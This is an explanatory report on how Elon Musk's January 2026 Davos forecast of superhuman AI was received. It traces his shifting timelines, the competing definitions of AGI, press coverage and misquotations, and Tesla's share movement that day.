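# How Elon Musk's Davos 2026 forecast of superhuman AI was received

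## What Musk predicted at Davos, and his earlier versions of it

On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk told the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, and would exist no later than 2027. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

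By early 2026 several heads of AI companies had publicly given their timelines, or estimates of when a given level of AI would arrive, and Musk's was among the shortest. He had been making much the same forecast since March 2024. At first he gave the end of 2025 as the date, which had passed three weeks before he spoke in Davos.

Musk also had a financial stake in the forecast. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot (Optimus) and a driverless taxi service that depend on rapid progress in AI, and xAI was competing with OpenAI and others for billions of dollars from investors. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, and in March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Musk wrote that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up".

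### Half a minute in Davos

Musk had never appeared at a Davos meeting before. In 2023, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk, a fierce Davos critic, tells World Economic Forum*, he said the gathering was becoming an "unelected world government" that nobody had asked for. His interviewer was Larry Fink, who heads the investment firm BlackRock and, as the Forum's interim co-chair, was in effect the host. Fink was friendly. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he begins by congratulating Musk on Tesla's compounded return to shareholders (43 percent, against BlackRock's 21) and ends by calling him a great friend.

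They talked for about 31 minutes, mostly about topics other than superhuman AI, so a reaction to "what Musk said at Davos" may concern a different prediction. Musk said that robots would one day outnumber people and that Tesla would probably be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. He called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem" and expected Tesla's robotaxis to be very widespread in the United States by the end of 2026. He hoped SpaceX would show within the year that its Starship rocket was fully reusable, and said that within two or three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in orbit.

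Near the end of their conversation, Fink asked Musk what success with AI or space technology would look like in 10 or 20 years, and whether he felt surer about the next three, five or ten years. Musk said he did not know what would happen in 10 years, but that given the rate at which AI was progressing, "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year, "and I would say no later than next year". By 2030 or 2031, "call it five years from now", he said AI would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively".

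Musk's whole answer runs from 27:05 to 27:36 in Rev's *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026). Fink said "Wow" after the part about 2027. When Musk had finished, Fink said that they had only a few minutes left and that he wanted to "humanize" his guest, and he asked Musk who had inspired him. He did not ask what "smarter" meant, how anyone would tell, or what had happened to the same forecast for 2025.

Musk's answer has three parts, and he was not equally confident in them. He said such an AI "might" arrive by the end of 2026, eleven months away, so its absence on 31 December would not prove him wrong. He was much firmer about 2027. "I would say" softens the tone, but "no later than" sets a deadline, so this part of the forecast can be proved wrong. He qualified the collective forecast with "probably". The Forum's page sets one line of the interview in large type, the one about the end of 2026, which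 includes the "might" but not the deadline. Some newspapers were less careful with his wording. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026), for example, had Musk saying "Definitely by next year".

Musk attached no condition to these predictions, although about 15 minutes earlier he had told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor for deploying AI. He said that, perhaps before the end of 2026, the world would be making more chips than it could power. The two statements are compatible, because the power limit was about deploying AI rather than inventing it, but neither man connected them.

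Musk ended by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". This was an unusual way to close half an hour of predictions with dates attached, but he meant it as general advice, and it would be unfair to read it as an admission that his dates were wrong.

### What "smarter than any human" could mean

Discussions of such forecasts usually refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do the full range of mental work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The physicist Max Tegmark defines the terms similarly in *Life 3.0*, where AGI does any cognitive task at least as well as humans and superintelligence is far beyond the human level.

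In practice, speakers choose their own thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. Gizmodo, writing about an earlier Musk forecast, pointed out that AGI has no agreed definition. It added that even IBM's definition, AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task", leaves room to argue over what "cognitive abilities" and "any task" mean. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a German newspaper in 2025 that AI would start to feel like superintelligence to him once it made scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own (Fortune, 2025). Some coverage of Musk in April 2024, such as The News International's *Elon Musk worried about superhuman AI take over?*, used "superhuman" for AI that beats any one person at a given task and "superintelligent" for AI that beats all people put together.

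Musk has used these terms inconsistently. In April 2024 he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human", a stricter definition than most people use. In 2025 he defined "digital superintelligence" in nearly the same way. In his Davos forecast he used neither term and named no test. His words can be read in at least three ways, and much of the later disagreement over whether he was right depends on which reading a critic has in mind.

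Reading A, the least demanding, is that AI beats the best humans on most hard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Musk made a roughly similar claim about Grok 4 when his company xAI launched it in July 2025, calling it smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Exam scores can show whether AI meets Reading A, but they are weak evidence of other abilities, since many people who do very well in exams cannot run a laboratory.

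Reading B means that AI matches the best specialists in nearly every field of mental work. The closest published wording comes from the AI company Anthropic, which said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would have intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. The blogger jessicata included the statement in a yearly collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter pointed out that Nobel-winning work takes years. A system that equals a laureate over a week of work could therefore fit Anthropic's description without ever making a prize-winning discovery. Anyone who uses reading B has to specify how long the work can take.

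Reading C takes the phrase in its strongest sense, that AI is better than any human at anything. This matches Musk's own 2025 definition of digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything". It is easy to refute, because one task that one person still does better is enough. It is also unclear whether physical tasks count, such as making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, since "smarter" suggests mental work but "anything" is broader. Including them makes a large difference.

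Musk's earlier statements suggest he meant C. He said "at anything" at least twice in 2025, and in October 2024 he spoke of AI doing anything a human can do. But he left those words out at Davos, so a listener who had not heard the earlier versions could reasonably have understood A or B.

### The same forecast, with earlier dates

In 2023 Musk was still predicting "full" AGI for 2029, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2024). He gave an earlier date in March 2024, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029 and called that estimate conservative. Musk replied on his social network X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", as FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported.

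A few weeks later, on 8 April, he said it again at more length to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's largest shareholders. This is the best known of the early versions, though it is looser than people tend to remember. Musk's guess was "around the end of next year", but when the talk turned to AGI he said "probably next year, within two years", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024). So 2026 was already his outer limit in the spring of 2024. The Irish Times also reported that his forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up.

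In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI would do anything a human can within a year or two, and Fortune (2024) noted that he was raising billions for xAI at the time. In a post on X that December he returned to the end of 2025, as Novyny.LIVE's *Elon Musk predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence* reported. In 2025 he began to move the dates back. Jessicata's collection quotes him as saying that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By September, on the *All-In* podcast, he had weakened "for sure" to "might". The wording comes from the machine transcript in Speak AI's *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI*, and the date from Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). In December he told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI as soon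 as 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. Nine days before Davos, Fortune (2026) reported on an interview for the podcast *Moonshots* in which he said AGI would arrive in 2026.

| When | Where | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Post on X | Probably 2025 | Probably by 2029 | FOX 35 Orlando |
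| 8 April 2024 | Interview with Tangen | Around the end of 2025; AGI "within two years" | Probably within five years (2029) | The Irish Times, BusinessLIVE |
| October 2024 | Riyadh conference | Anything a human can do, within one or two years | Probably about three years after that | Fortune |
| December 2024 | Post on X | By the end of 2025 | Possibly 2027 or 2028; about 100 percent likely by 2030 | Novyny.LIVE |
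| 2025 | Public remarks | Perhaps 2025, otherwise 2026 "for sure" | Not given | jessicata |
| September 2025 | *All-In* podcast | Might come as soon as 2026 | Probably around 2030 | Speak AI |
| December 2025 | xAI staff meeting | AGI as soon as 2026 | Not given | Entrepreneur |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | AGI in 2026 | "Confident" of 2030 | Fortune |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | Might come by the end of 2026; no later than 2027 | Probably by 2030 or 2031 | World Economic Forum |

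In the 21 months between the Tangen interview and Davos, Musk's near date for superhuman AI moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, and his outer limit moved from 2026 to 2027. Each date slipped by about a year, which is less than the time that had passed, so the predicted arrival was closer at Davos than it had been at the interview. If that pattern held, the current date would eventually catch up with his forecast.

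Musk's forecast of when AI will exceed all humans combined has held up worse. He put it five years away in April 2024, five years away again at Davos, and still about five years away in a July 2026 video interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He also became less confident. In December 2024 he gave odds of practically 100 percent that it would happen by 2030. At Davos, thirteen months later, he said "probably" and added 2031 as a possible date.

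The Davos forecast was one of Musk's more cautious versions. In 2025 he had been sure that superhuman AI would arrive in 2026, but at Davos he only thought it possible. The claim was astonishing to anyone hearing it for the first time on 22 January, but people who had followed his forecasts since 2024 could have concluded that he was giving himself another year.

### The reasoning behind the dates

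At Davos the only reason Musk gave was the speed of progress, but he had said more on other occasions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him at length in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an open letter written the day after the Tangen interview. Musk said that the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. On the *All-In* podcast he added a rule of thumb that ten times the computing power might double the intelligence, say from an IQ of 100 to one of 200. On *Moonshots* he claimed that AI models could hold about a hundred times more intelligence per gigabyte than they did then, and he spoke of a tenfold improvement every year for the foreseeable future.

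This is a respectable argument that AI would get much better quickly, but it is incomplete as an argument for a particular year. Extrapolating to the point where AI passes the smartest human requires a scale that measures both, and Musk never supplied one. IQ does not work because it ranks people against other people and has no clear meaning at several times the human maximum. His rates are also inconsistent. If hardware grows tenfold a year and tenfold hardware doubles intelligence, then intelligence doubles every year, which is far less than a tenfold improvement.

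Musk's forecast that AI will overtake humanity collectively requires further assumptions. Suppose, crudely, that a group's intelligence is the sum of its members' intelligence. Eight billion people would then have eight billion times the intelligence of one person, or almost ten factors of ten. If AI improved tenfold each year, a single AI that had just overtaken one human would need about ten years to overtake everybody, but Musk allowed about four. A million copies of that AI running side by side would need about four. His two dates can therefore fit together if he was counting all the world's machines at once, as he seemed to do in April 2024 when he spoke of the total amount of "sentient compute" exceeding all humans. Marcus replied that he did not really understand this part of the prediction and asked what sentient compute was. His question is fair, because humanity's achievements owe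 a lot to how people divide up work and argue with each other, which adding up individual intelligence does not capture.

### How the 2024 version fared

Within a day of the forecast, Morris (2024) wrote in Fortune, in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when they concern products he is trying to sell. Musk had been promising self-driving Teslas for years, he had once planned to fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck had come out more than two years late. Morris also mentioned that Musk was seeking billions from investors for xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion. These are reasons to be wary of Musk's dates, but they aren't evidence about AI itself, and he could still be right.

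Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, promptly raised the offer to $10 million. In 2022, Marcus had drafted a $100,000 bet against Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029 (Marcus, 2022). Musk's staff did not reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about the new offer, and on a prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers, 93 percent thought Musk would not accept.

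Marcus wrote a few days later that in Musk's place he would not have accepted either. He took the forecast to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, which is close to reading C. On those terms he needed only one counter-example to win, and he thought there were at least hundreds, possibly millions. He listed things he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025, including mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, following the plot of an unfamiliar film and knowing when to laugh, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. He also listed babysitting, cleaning an unfamiliar house and riding a mountain bike through a forest. Those last three are hardly "intellectual work", so the list goes beyond Marcus's own account of the claim. He conceded that AI might manage a few of the tasks in time, but not all. Mind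 Matters recorded him saying in October 2024, after the Riyadh speech, that the million-dollar offer still stood.

Musk's silence is not evidence for or against the forecast, since a man of his wealth has little reason to care about $10 million and the terms were terrible for him. The episode does show that he and Marcus meant very different things by "smarter than any human". Musk spoke as if the phrase described a level that a machine passes at some moment, while Marcus treated it as a claim about every item on an endless list of things humans can do.

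At the end of 2025, jessicata graded the March 2024 wording of the forecast in the annual review on LessWrong, calling it "mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". In AI, "jagged" describes systems that can outdo experts at one task and fail at a similar one that looks easier. Such systems fall well short of reading C, but the forecast was not plainly false because they may already outperform every human on some tests. The caveat would have been unnecessary if Musk had named a test in 2024.

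Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, though jessicata warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts mostly expect a lot from it. Other predictions underestimated AI. In 2023 jessicata guessed that it would still struggle with a certain kind of word puzzle, or a similar task that humans find easy, and later marked that guess false. Marcus did better, predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025, but a reader objected that one recent model could probably pass a programming task on the list.

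On 13 January 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) introduced a podcast episode by recalling Musk's forecast that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, along with predictions for the same year by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The host said without qualification that none of it had happened, and that if the people at the centre of the industry could not work out what was coming, he doubted that he could. The same day, Fortune published its report on the *Moonshots* interview, in which Musk gave a new date of 2026.

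## How the news reported the forecast in its first days

Most people who heard of the Davos forecast learned of it from news reports, which varied considerably by location. Indian outlets put superhuman AI in their headlines. Large American and European outlets mostly put Musk's robots there instead, and some left the forecast out. Reporters also changed his wording, often making him sound more certain than he had been. Almost nobody mentioned that the date in the 2024 version of his forecast had passed three weeks earlier.

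### A crowded week

Musk joined the programme at the last minute, when Donald Trump's ambition to acquire Greenland was already a major topic at the meeting. Brezar (2026) noted in Euronews' *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* that Trump had addressed the Forum the day before. Musk had to compete with headlines such as CBS News' *Trump says he won't take Greenland by force as allies push back*.

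*Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), shows how full 22 January was. The US government used the congress centre that day for an event on Trump's new Board of Peace and a plan to rebuild Gaza. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, got a standing ovation for a speech in which he said that events over Greenland were moving "too fast for Europe". There were sessions on world trade and on Venezuela, whose president the United States had removed by force a few weeks before. The bloggers gave Musk a long entry but left out the Davos forecast. Only two sentences of the entry come under the heading of AI, one about the collective forecast and the other about data centres in orbit.

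One of Musk's own jokes also competed with the forecast for coverage. Fink opened by mentioning that day's peace agreement, and Musk's first remark in the World Economic Forum's transcript is a pun on "peace" and "piece", as in a little piece of Greenland. Brezar heard "limited laughter", and TechSpot, a technology site, called the response muted. Euronews still published a separate article about the joke the next day, while Brezar's main report had only one sentence on superhuman AI below its opening summary.

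Other people in Davos were also arguing about AI, and Kahn (2026) covered their dispute for Fortune the morning after Musk spoke, in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

News about Greenland may well have kept Musk off some front pages. But once editors had decided to cover him, they were choosing between the forecast and the rest of his interview, and the Greenland news cannot explain that choice.

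### Robots in the West, superhuman AI in India

Large Western outlets led with robots, electricity or Musk's quarrel with Davos. Indian outlets led with superhuman AI, but most specialist technology outlets did not.

In the United States, CBS News combined two of the expected subjects, robots outnumbering humans and Musk's past attacks on the Forum. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) and Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Tesla will likely sell humanoid robots* both led with the plan to sell Optimus by the end of 2027. Fortune was more original. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, focused on Musk's belief that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, and wrote another story that day about the shortage of electricity for AI chips. Euronews chose robots, as did Free Malaysia Today's *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all*,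 apparently a report from the French news agency AFP. A line under that headline did mention AI smarter than any human.

The Indian headlines could hardly be more different. Six of them put AI's intelligence first:

- NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026)
- NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*
- Business Today's report that such AI "is coming by next year"
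- Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026)
- Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively* (2026), from the news agency ANI
- Storyboard18's *Elon Musk warns AI could surpass human intelligence by 2031* (2026)

However, only NDTV's second story and Business Today used the Davos forecast in their headlines. The other four used the collective forecast or a vaguer version of it. Firstpost wrote in its full headline that AI would become smarter than "humans" in the next five years, and Storyboard18 wrote that it would surpass "human intelligence" by 2031. Someone who read only those headlines would have thought Musk expected AI to pass the human level four or five years later than he had said.

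Technology and trade outlets led with different parts of the talk. Inside Telecom's *Musk Tells Davos AI Will Be Smarter than Humanity by Early 2027* led with the AI forecast, as did PPC Land (2026), a trade site that put the collective forecast in its headline. Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* and TMTPost's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Outnumber Humans* led with robots. Technology Magazine's *Tesla's Musk Lays Out the Future of Self-Driving Cars* led with cars, and TechSpot led with Musk's claim that ageing is a solvable problem. Two others focused on Musk's habits as a forecaster. Quartz, an American business site, presented the talk as a rerun, and CleanTechnica, in *Elon's Promises At Davos* (2026), asked whether anyone could still believe him.

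Outlets elsewhere differed in which of Musk's remarks they put first. *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026), in Nigeria's Vanguard, opened with AI, as did *马斯克在达沃斯预测* ("Musk predicts at Davos") (李, 2026), on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. GDN Online, in Bahrain, opened with Musk's complaint about American tariffs on solar panels.

The table compares thirteen of these reports that were easy to find, so any count applies only to these thirteen and not to the world's press as a whole.

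| Report | Country | Led with | Did "might" survive? | Doubt, or Musk's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV, first story | India | AI smarter than all of humanity in five years | No ("already") | None |
| NDTV, second story | India | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 | In the quotation, not in the headline | None about the forecast |
| Business Today | India | AI smarter than any human by 2027 | As "may" | None |
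| Firstpost | India | AI smarter than humans in five years | As "could" | None |
| Umeh, Vanguard | Nigeria | An AI boom; machines may outthink humans | As "may" | None |
| 李, Huanqiu | China | AI overtaking all of humanity; more robots than people | In the quotation | Gives his 2024 forecast without comment |
| Inside Telecom | Not given | AI smarter than humanity by early 2027 | No | Calls the outcome "questionable" |
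| Free Malaysia Today | Malaysia | Robots for all | No | "Optimistic" in quotation marks |
| Brezar, Euronews | Europe | More robots than people | No | None |
| CBS News | United States | More robots than people; Musk as a critic of Davos | Forecast absent | None |
| Rogelberg, Fortune | United States | Saving humanity as the only intelligent life | Forecast absent | Delays to Optimus |
| Quartz | United States | Musk repeating himself | Yes | Missed dates for self-driving cars |
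| CleanTechnica | United States | Musk's promises | No | Missed dates for robots, robotaxis and Mars |

Seven of the thirteen reports led with AI's growing intelligence. They included all four Indian reports but none of the five from the United States and Europe.

A larger set of headlines in other languages is mostly about robots, but it is biased because the articles were grouped around the sale of robots. The set comes from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that collects news about possible harms from AI. OECD's *Elon Musk Announces Plans to Commercialize Tesla's Humanoid Robots by 2027* (2026) lists 27 French, Italian and Slovak headlines dated 22 to 26 January. Just one, from the Guinean outlet Lejourguinee, led with superhuman AI. The list does show that the Optimus story was widely covered, including by Le Figaro, France 24 and several Slovak business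 pages. It also includes five Spanish-language headlines from 27 to 30 January, three of which led with AI overtaking humans.

The split between countries probably arose partly because a date for selling robots is company news about Tesla, which American business desks follow closely, whereas the AI forecast had been around since 2024. Copying also contributed. Both NDTV stories and Firstpost quote Musk as saying "If things go well, we expect to sell humanoid robots", but "if things go well" does not appear in the transcript. NDTV's first story, Firstpost and Ada Derana's *AI could be smarter than all of humanity in five years* (2026), from Sri Lanka, all have him comparing AI with "any individual human" and with humanity "combined", when he said "any human" and "collectively". These outlets were evidently drawing on one another or on a common source, so the six Indian headlines were not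 six independent judgments about what mattered.

Copying does not fully explain the order in which reports presented the predictions, though. 李 cited Euronews and Business Insider as sources but put AI ahead of robots, while Euronews put robots first.

### How the wording changed

Eleven of the thirteen reports included some version of the Davos forecast. Six kept a hedge about 2026, even if only in a quotation, and five dropped it.

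NDTV's first story changed the forecast the most, reporting that Musk had said AI was "already" smarter than any individual human in 2026. Turning a forecast into a claim about the present was a serious error, because a reader could dismiss that claim immediately by trying a chatbot, while nobody could test what Musk had actually said until the end of 2026 at the earliest. In the same sentence, NDTV weakened his forecast about humanity collectively, writing that AI "may" overtake it within five years when he had said it probably would.

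Business Today's "Definitely by next year" is a smaller distortion. Musk's phrase, "no later than next year", is also firm, and a reporter taking notes could easily have shortened it. But Business Today put its version in quotation marks and dropped "I would say", which turned an estimate into a guarantee. Haste probably explains much of this, since the updated story was online by 10:29 p.m. Indian time, just before 6 p.m. in Davos.

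NDTV's second story mispunctuated Musk's forecast. He finished a sentence about 2027 and began a new one about 2030 or 2031, but NDTV ran the two together, so that he appears to say AI will overtake humanity as a whole "no later than next year, probably by 2030 or 2031". The quotation contradicts itself and loses his deadline for AI smarter than any one human. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* reproduced the garbled sentence, which suggests that nobody there compared it with the recording.

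Inside Telecom got both dates wrong. Its headline says AI will overtake humanity by early 2027, about three years earlier than Musk forecast, and its opening paragraph says AI will exceed any individual human by the end of 2025, which had already passed. The article also credits Musk with calling for urgent, coordinated governance, but in the transcript he says only that "we need to be very careful with AI" and that he doesn't want to end up in a *Terminator* film. The article says he "accelerated" the timeline, when he had pushed it back a year. It links to NDTV's second story, so the writer had probably seen a report with more accurate dates.

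CleanTechnica gave too late a date for Musk's forecast of AI smarter than all of humanity collectively, reporting 2035 instead of 2030 or 2031. *At Davos, Elon Musk Sets Aggressive Timelines*, from the news aggregator Particle, has the same wrong year, so the error may have begun elsewhere. CleanTechnica also left out Musk's "might", quoting him as saying "I think we have AI that is smarter than any human this year".

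Some reporters kept Musk's dates but made him sound alarmed. Firstpost wrote that he had "once again sounded the alarm", and Storyboard18 that he had "renewed warnings". In the interview he called himself very optimistic about the future, and his words of caution came near the beginning, long before the forecast. He spoke only of "the rate at which AI is progressing", but several outlets reported him as saying that AI was exceeding expectations. Business Today wrote that progress was faster than "most people" realise, Umeh wrote "most policymakers and institutions", and Firstpost wrote "most experts".

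Some news reports also changed the date in Musk's robot forecast. Musk expected to sell Optimus robots by the end of 2027, but the Italian newspaper L'Unione Sarda reported that they would be on the market by the end of 2026. The Italian edition of Tom's Hardware published two headlines on the same day, one with each date.

As host, the Forum had the recording and no need to hurry. Its official write-up, *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), softened the forecast. It leads with the "abundant" future that Musk promised and keeps his "might", but leaves out the 2027 deadline. It also says, without attributing the claim to Musk, that the pace of AI progress "is exponential", a word Musk had used for the production of AI chips. The live blog made the collective forecast firmer by fixing it at 2030 and dropping "probably".

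Akram was franker about the event, calling the discussion "at times somewhat awkward", a striking remark for a host to publish about a star guest. Other accounts support this. Brezar and Quartz both report that Fink thought the opening applause was too thin and told the audience to start again, an exchange missing from the Forum's transcript. Free Malaysia Today described a packed hall and a "remarkably subdued" conversation. Inside Telecom, by contrast, wrote that Musk had delivered "a jolt to the global elite" and that his forecast dominated discussion among the heads of state and business leaders, which is hard to believe given what else the heads of state had to discuss on 22 January.

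### What the sceptics checked

Several reporters plainly did not believe Musk, but their doubts were mostly about something other than superhuman AI.

Free Malaysia Today expressed the mildest doubt, by putting quotation marks around "optimistic" when it introduced Musk's forecasts. Musk had used the word himself, so the marks are defensible as quotation, but they also distance the paper from the forecasts. The report ends by calling his closing advice about optimism a "caveat", which gives the advice too much weight.

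Engadget was blunter, calling Musk "the master of unrealistic timetables" and saying there was very little evidence that his robots even worked, but it was criticizing the sale of Optimus. Rogelberg likewise reported that Optimus kept falling behind schedule and that Musk had said two days earlier that production would at first be "agonizingly slow". Rogelberg also quoted the historian Rebecca Charbonneau, who had argued in February 2025 that technologists like Musk treat the future as a race against catastrophe and use this to justify escalation, whatever the consequences. Her criticism is of his philosophy and would apply equally if all his dates turned out to be right.

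Quartz covered Musk's past predictions in the most detail. In 2019 he had promised more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure", and in 2020 he was "very confident" that Tesla's self-driving software would be complete by the end of the year. Quartz argued that such predictions keep regulators, utilities and investors working to Musk's timetable whether or not they come true, and that awe at AI is useful to a company seeking those groups' help.

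CleanTechnica came closest to checking Musk's record in full. It went through the interview promise by promise and compared several with earlier ones. Optimus was supposed to be ready in 2025, and a crewed flight to Mars had been planned for 2024. In July 2025, Musk had said robotaxis would cover half the US population by the end of that year. CleanTechnica made no such comparison in its section on AI, although his 2025 date for superhuman AI had just passed. It also misquoted him in that section and gave the wrong year for the collective forecast.

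The technology site Decrypt quoted an expert, Gary Marcus, who had offered Musk a bet on the 2024 version of the forecast. But Marcus made the quoted remark before Davos, and it was mainly about humanoid robots, so it was not a reaction to what Musk said there.

The reporters had a partial excuse for this. Musk's 2025 AI forecast was harder to check than forecasts about robotaxis or flights to Mars, because a reporter who wanted to call it a failure would first have had to decide what "smarter than any human" meant. Mentioning the earlier date required no such decision, but of the thirteen reports in the table, only 李's in Huanqiu did so. It recalled that in 2024 Musk had named the end of 2025 or 2026, but didn't point out that the first of those dates had passed.

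## Why Tesla's shares rose more than 4 percent that day

Tesla's shares closed at $449.36 on Thursday 22 January, up 4.15 percent. Most of the rise came in the afternoon, around the time Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had begun driving without a safety monitor in the car. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors believed his Davos forecast.

Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gives the day's gain as $17.92, which is 4.15 percent of Wednesday's $431.44 close, as listed in the previous day's *Stock Market Update*. It was Tesla's best session in two months, according to a report from the investors' network Stocktwits carried by Asianet Newsable.

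### Four possible causes

The Davos forecast probably doesn't explain the rise in Tesla's shares, because share prices respond to new information and Musk was repeating himself. He was also more cautious than he had been nine days earlier, so if investors learned anything from the forecast, it was that superhuman AI might take a little longer.

Musk's remarks about Tesla's products were more specific. He gave the end of 2027 as the date for selling Optimus, later than he had previously said, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He also hoped that European regulators would approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in February, and that China would follow at about the same time. The software still requires a driver to watch the road. The European date was only partly news, because the Dutch vehicle authority had said in November that it expected to decide in February, and other EU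 countries can recognise a Dutch approval. A Chinese government source soon rejected talk of imminent approval in China, according to a state media report cited in Benzinga's *Tesla China FSD Timeline Gets Pushback After Musk Davos Comments*.

The robotaxi announcement was separate from the talk. Musk made it on X, and it concerned something Tesla said it had already done.

Finally, the whole market was rising. On Tuesday Donald Trump's threat of tariffs on European countries over Greenland had sent shares down sharply. On Wednesday he dropped the threat, and Tesla gained 2.91 percent that day, before Musk spoke in Davos. The recovery continued on Thursday, and Reuters' *Wall Street ends up as investors buoyed by tariff relief, upbeat data* (2026) attributed the rise to both the tariff relief and good economic figures.

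### What Tesla announced in Austin

Tesla had started its Austin taxi service seven months earlier with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reproduces Musk's post, which began "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car." He then invited engineers to join Tesla and work on "real-world AI", which he thought was likely to lead to AGI, though he gave no date.

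The change was small. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the company was starting with "a few" unsupervised cars among others that still had safety monitors. Molla's *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis are operating without drivers, sending stock higher* put the Austin fleet at roughly 50 cars and cited a student's estimate that two or three of them were running without a monitor. The student tracks the service through its app. According to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*, his tracker had at one point found only 32 cars, usually with fewer than ten on the road at once.

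Videos showed black Teslas following the taxis with empty front seats, and Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) concluded that Tesla had moved its monitors into the car behind. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, agreed that Musk's wording was literally true. Tesla's rival Waymo had been offering driverless rides since 2018, and on the same Thursday it opened its service to paying passengers in Miami.

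Investors still had reason to care, because Musk had promised throughout 2025 to remove the monitors by the end of the year and had missed that date for paying customers. A first ride, even a carefully escorted one, made the rest of the plan seem more plausible. The investment bank Morgan Stanley called the change pivotal for Tesla's camera-only approach and repeated its forecast of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2026 and perhaps 5 million by 2040. But it kept its price target at $425, about 5 percent below that day's closing price, suggesting that it still thought the stock too expensive.

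### The day in New York time

New York is six hours behind Davos, so Musk spoke during the American morning. Tesla's shares were already up by then. The broker FXOpen noted in *Tesla (TSLA) Shares Jump After Musk's Davos Remarks* that they had opened above their previous level. At 11:30 a.m. the seven largest technology stocks were all higher and the Nasdaq Composite was up 1.0 percent, according to that morning's *Stock Market Update*.

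The best record of the market's first response is a note by the technology investor Gene Munster (2026). He wrote just after the talk that Tesla had risen 1 percent on Musk's comments and was up 1.5 percent on the day, with the Nasdaq up 1 percent. The note is marked 16:51, with no time zone. This cannot be New York time, because the market had closed by then with Tesla up more than 4 percent. If it is universal time, Munster was writing at 11:51 a.m. in New York, which fits the Nasdaq's level at 11:30. NDTV also reported a rise of about 1.5 percent after the comments.

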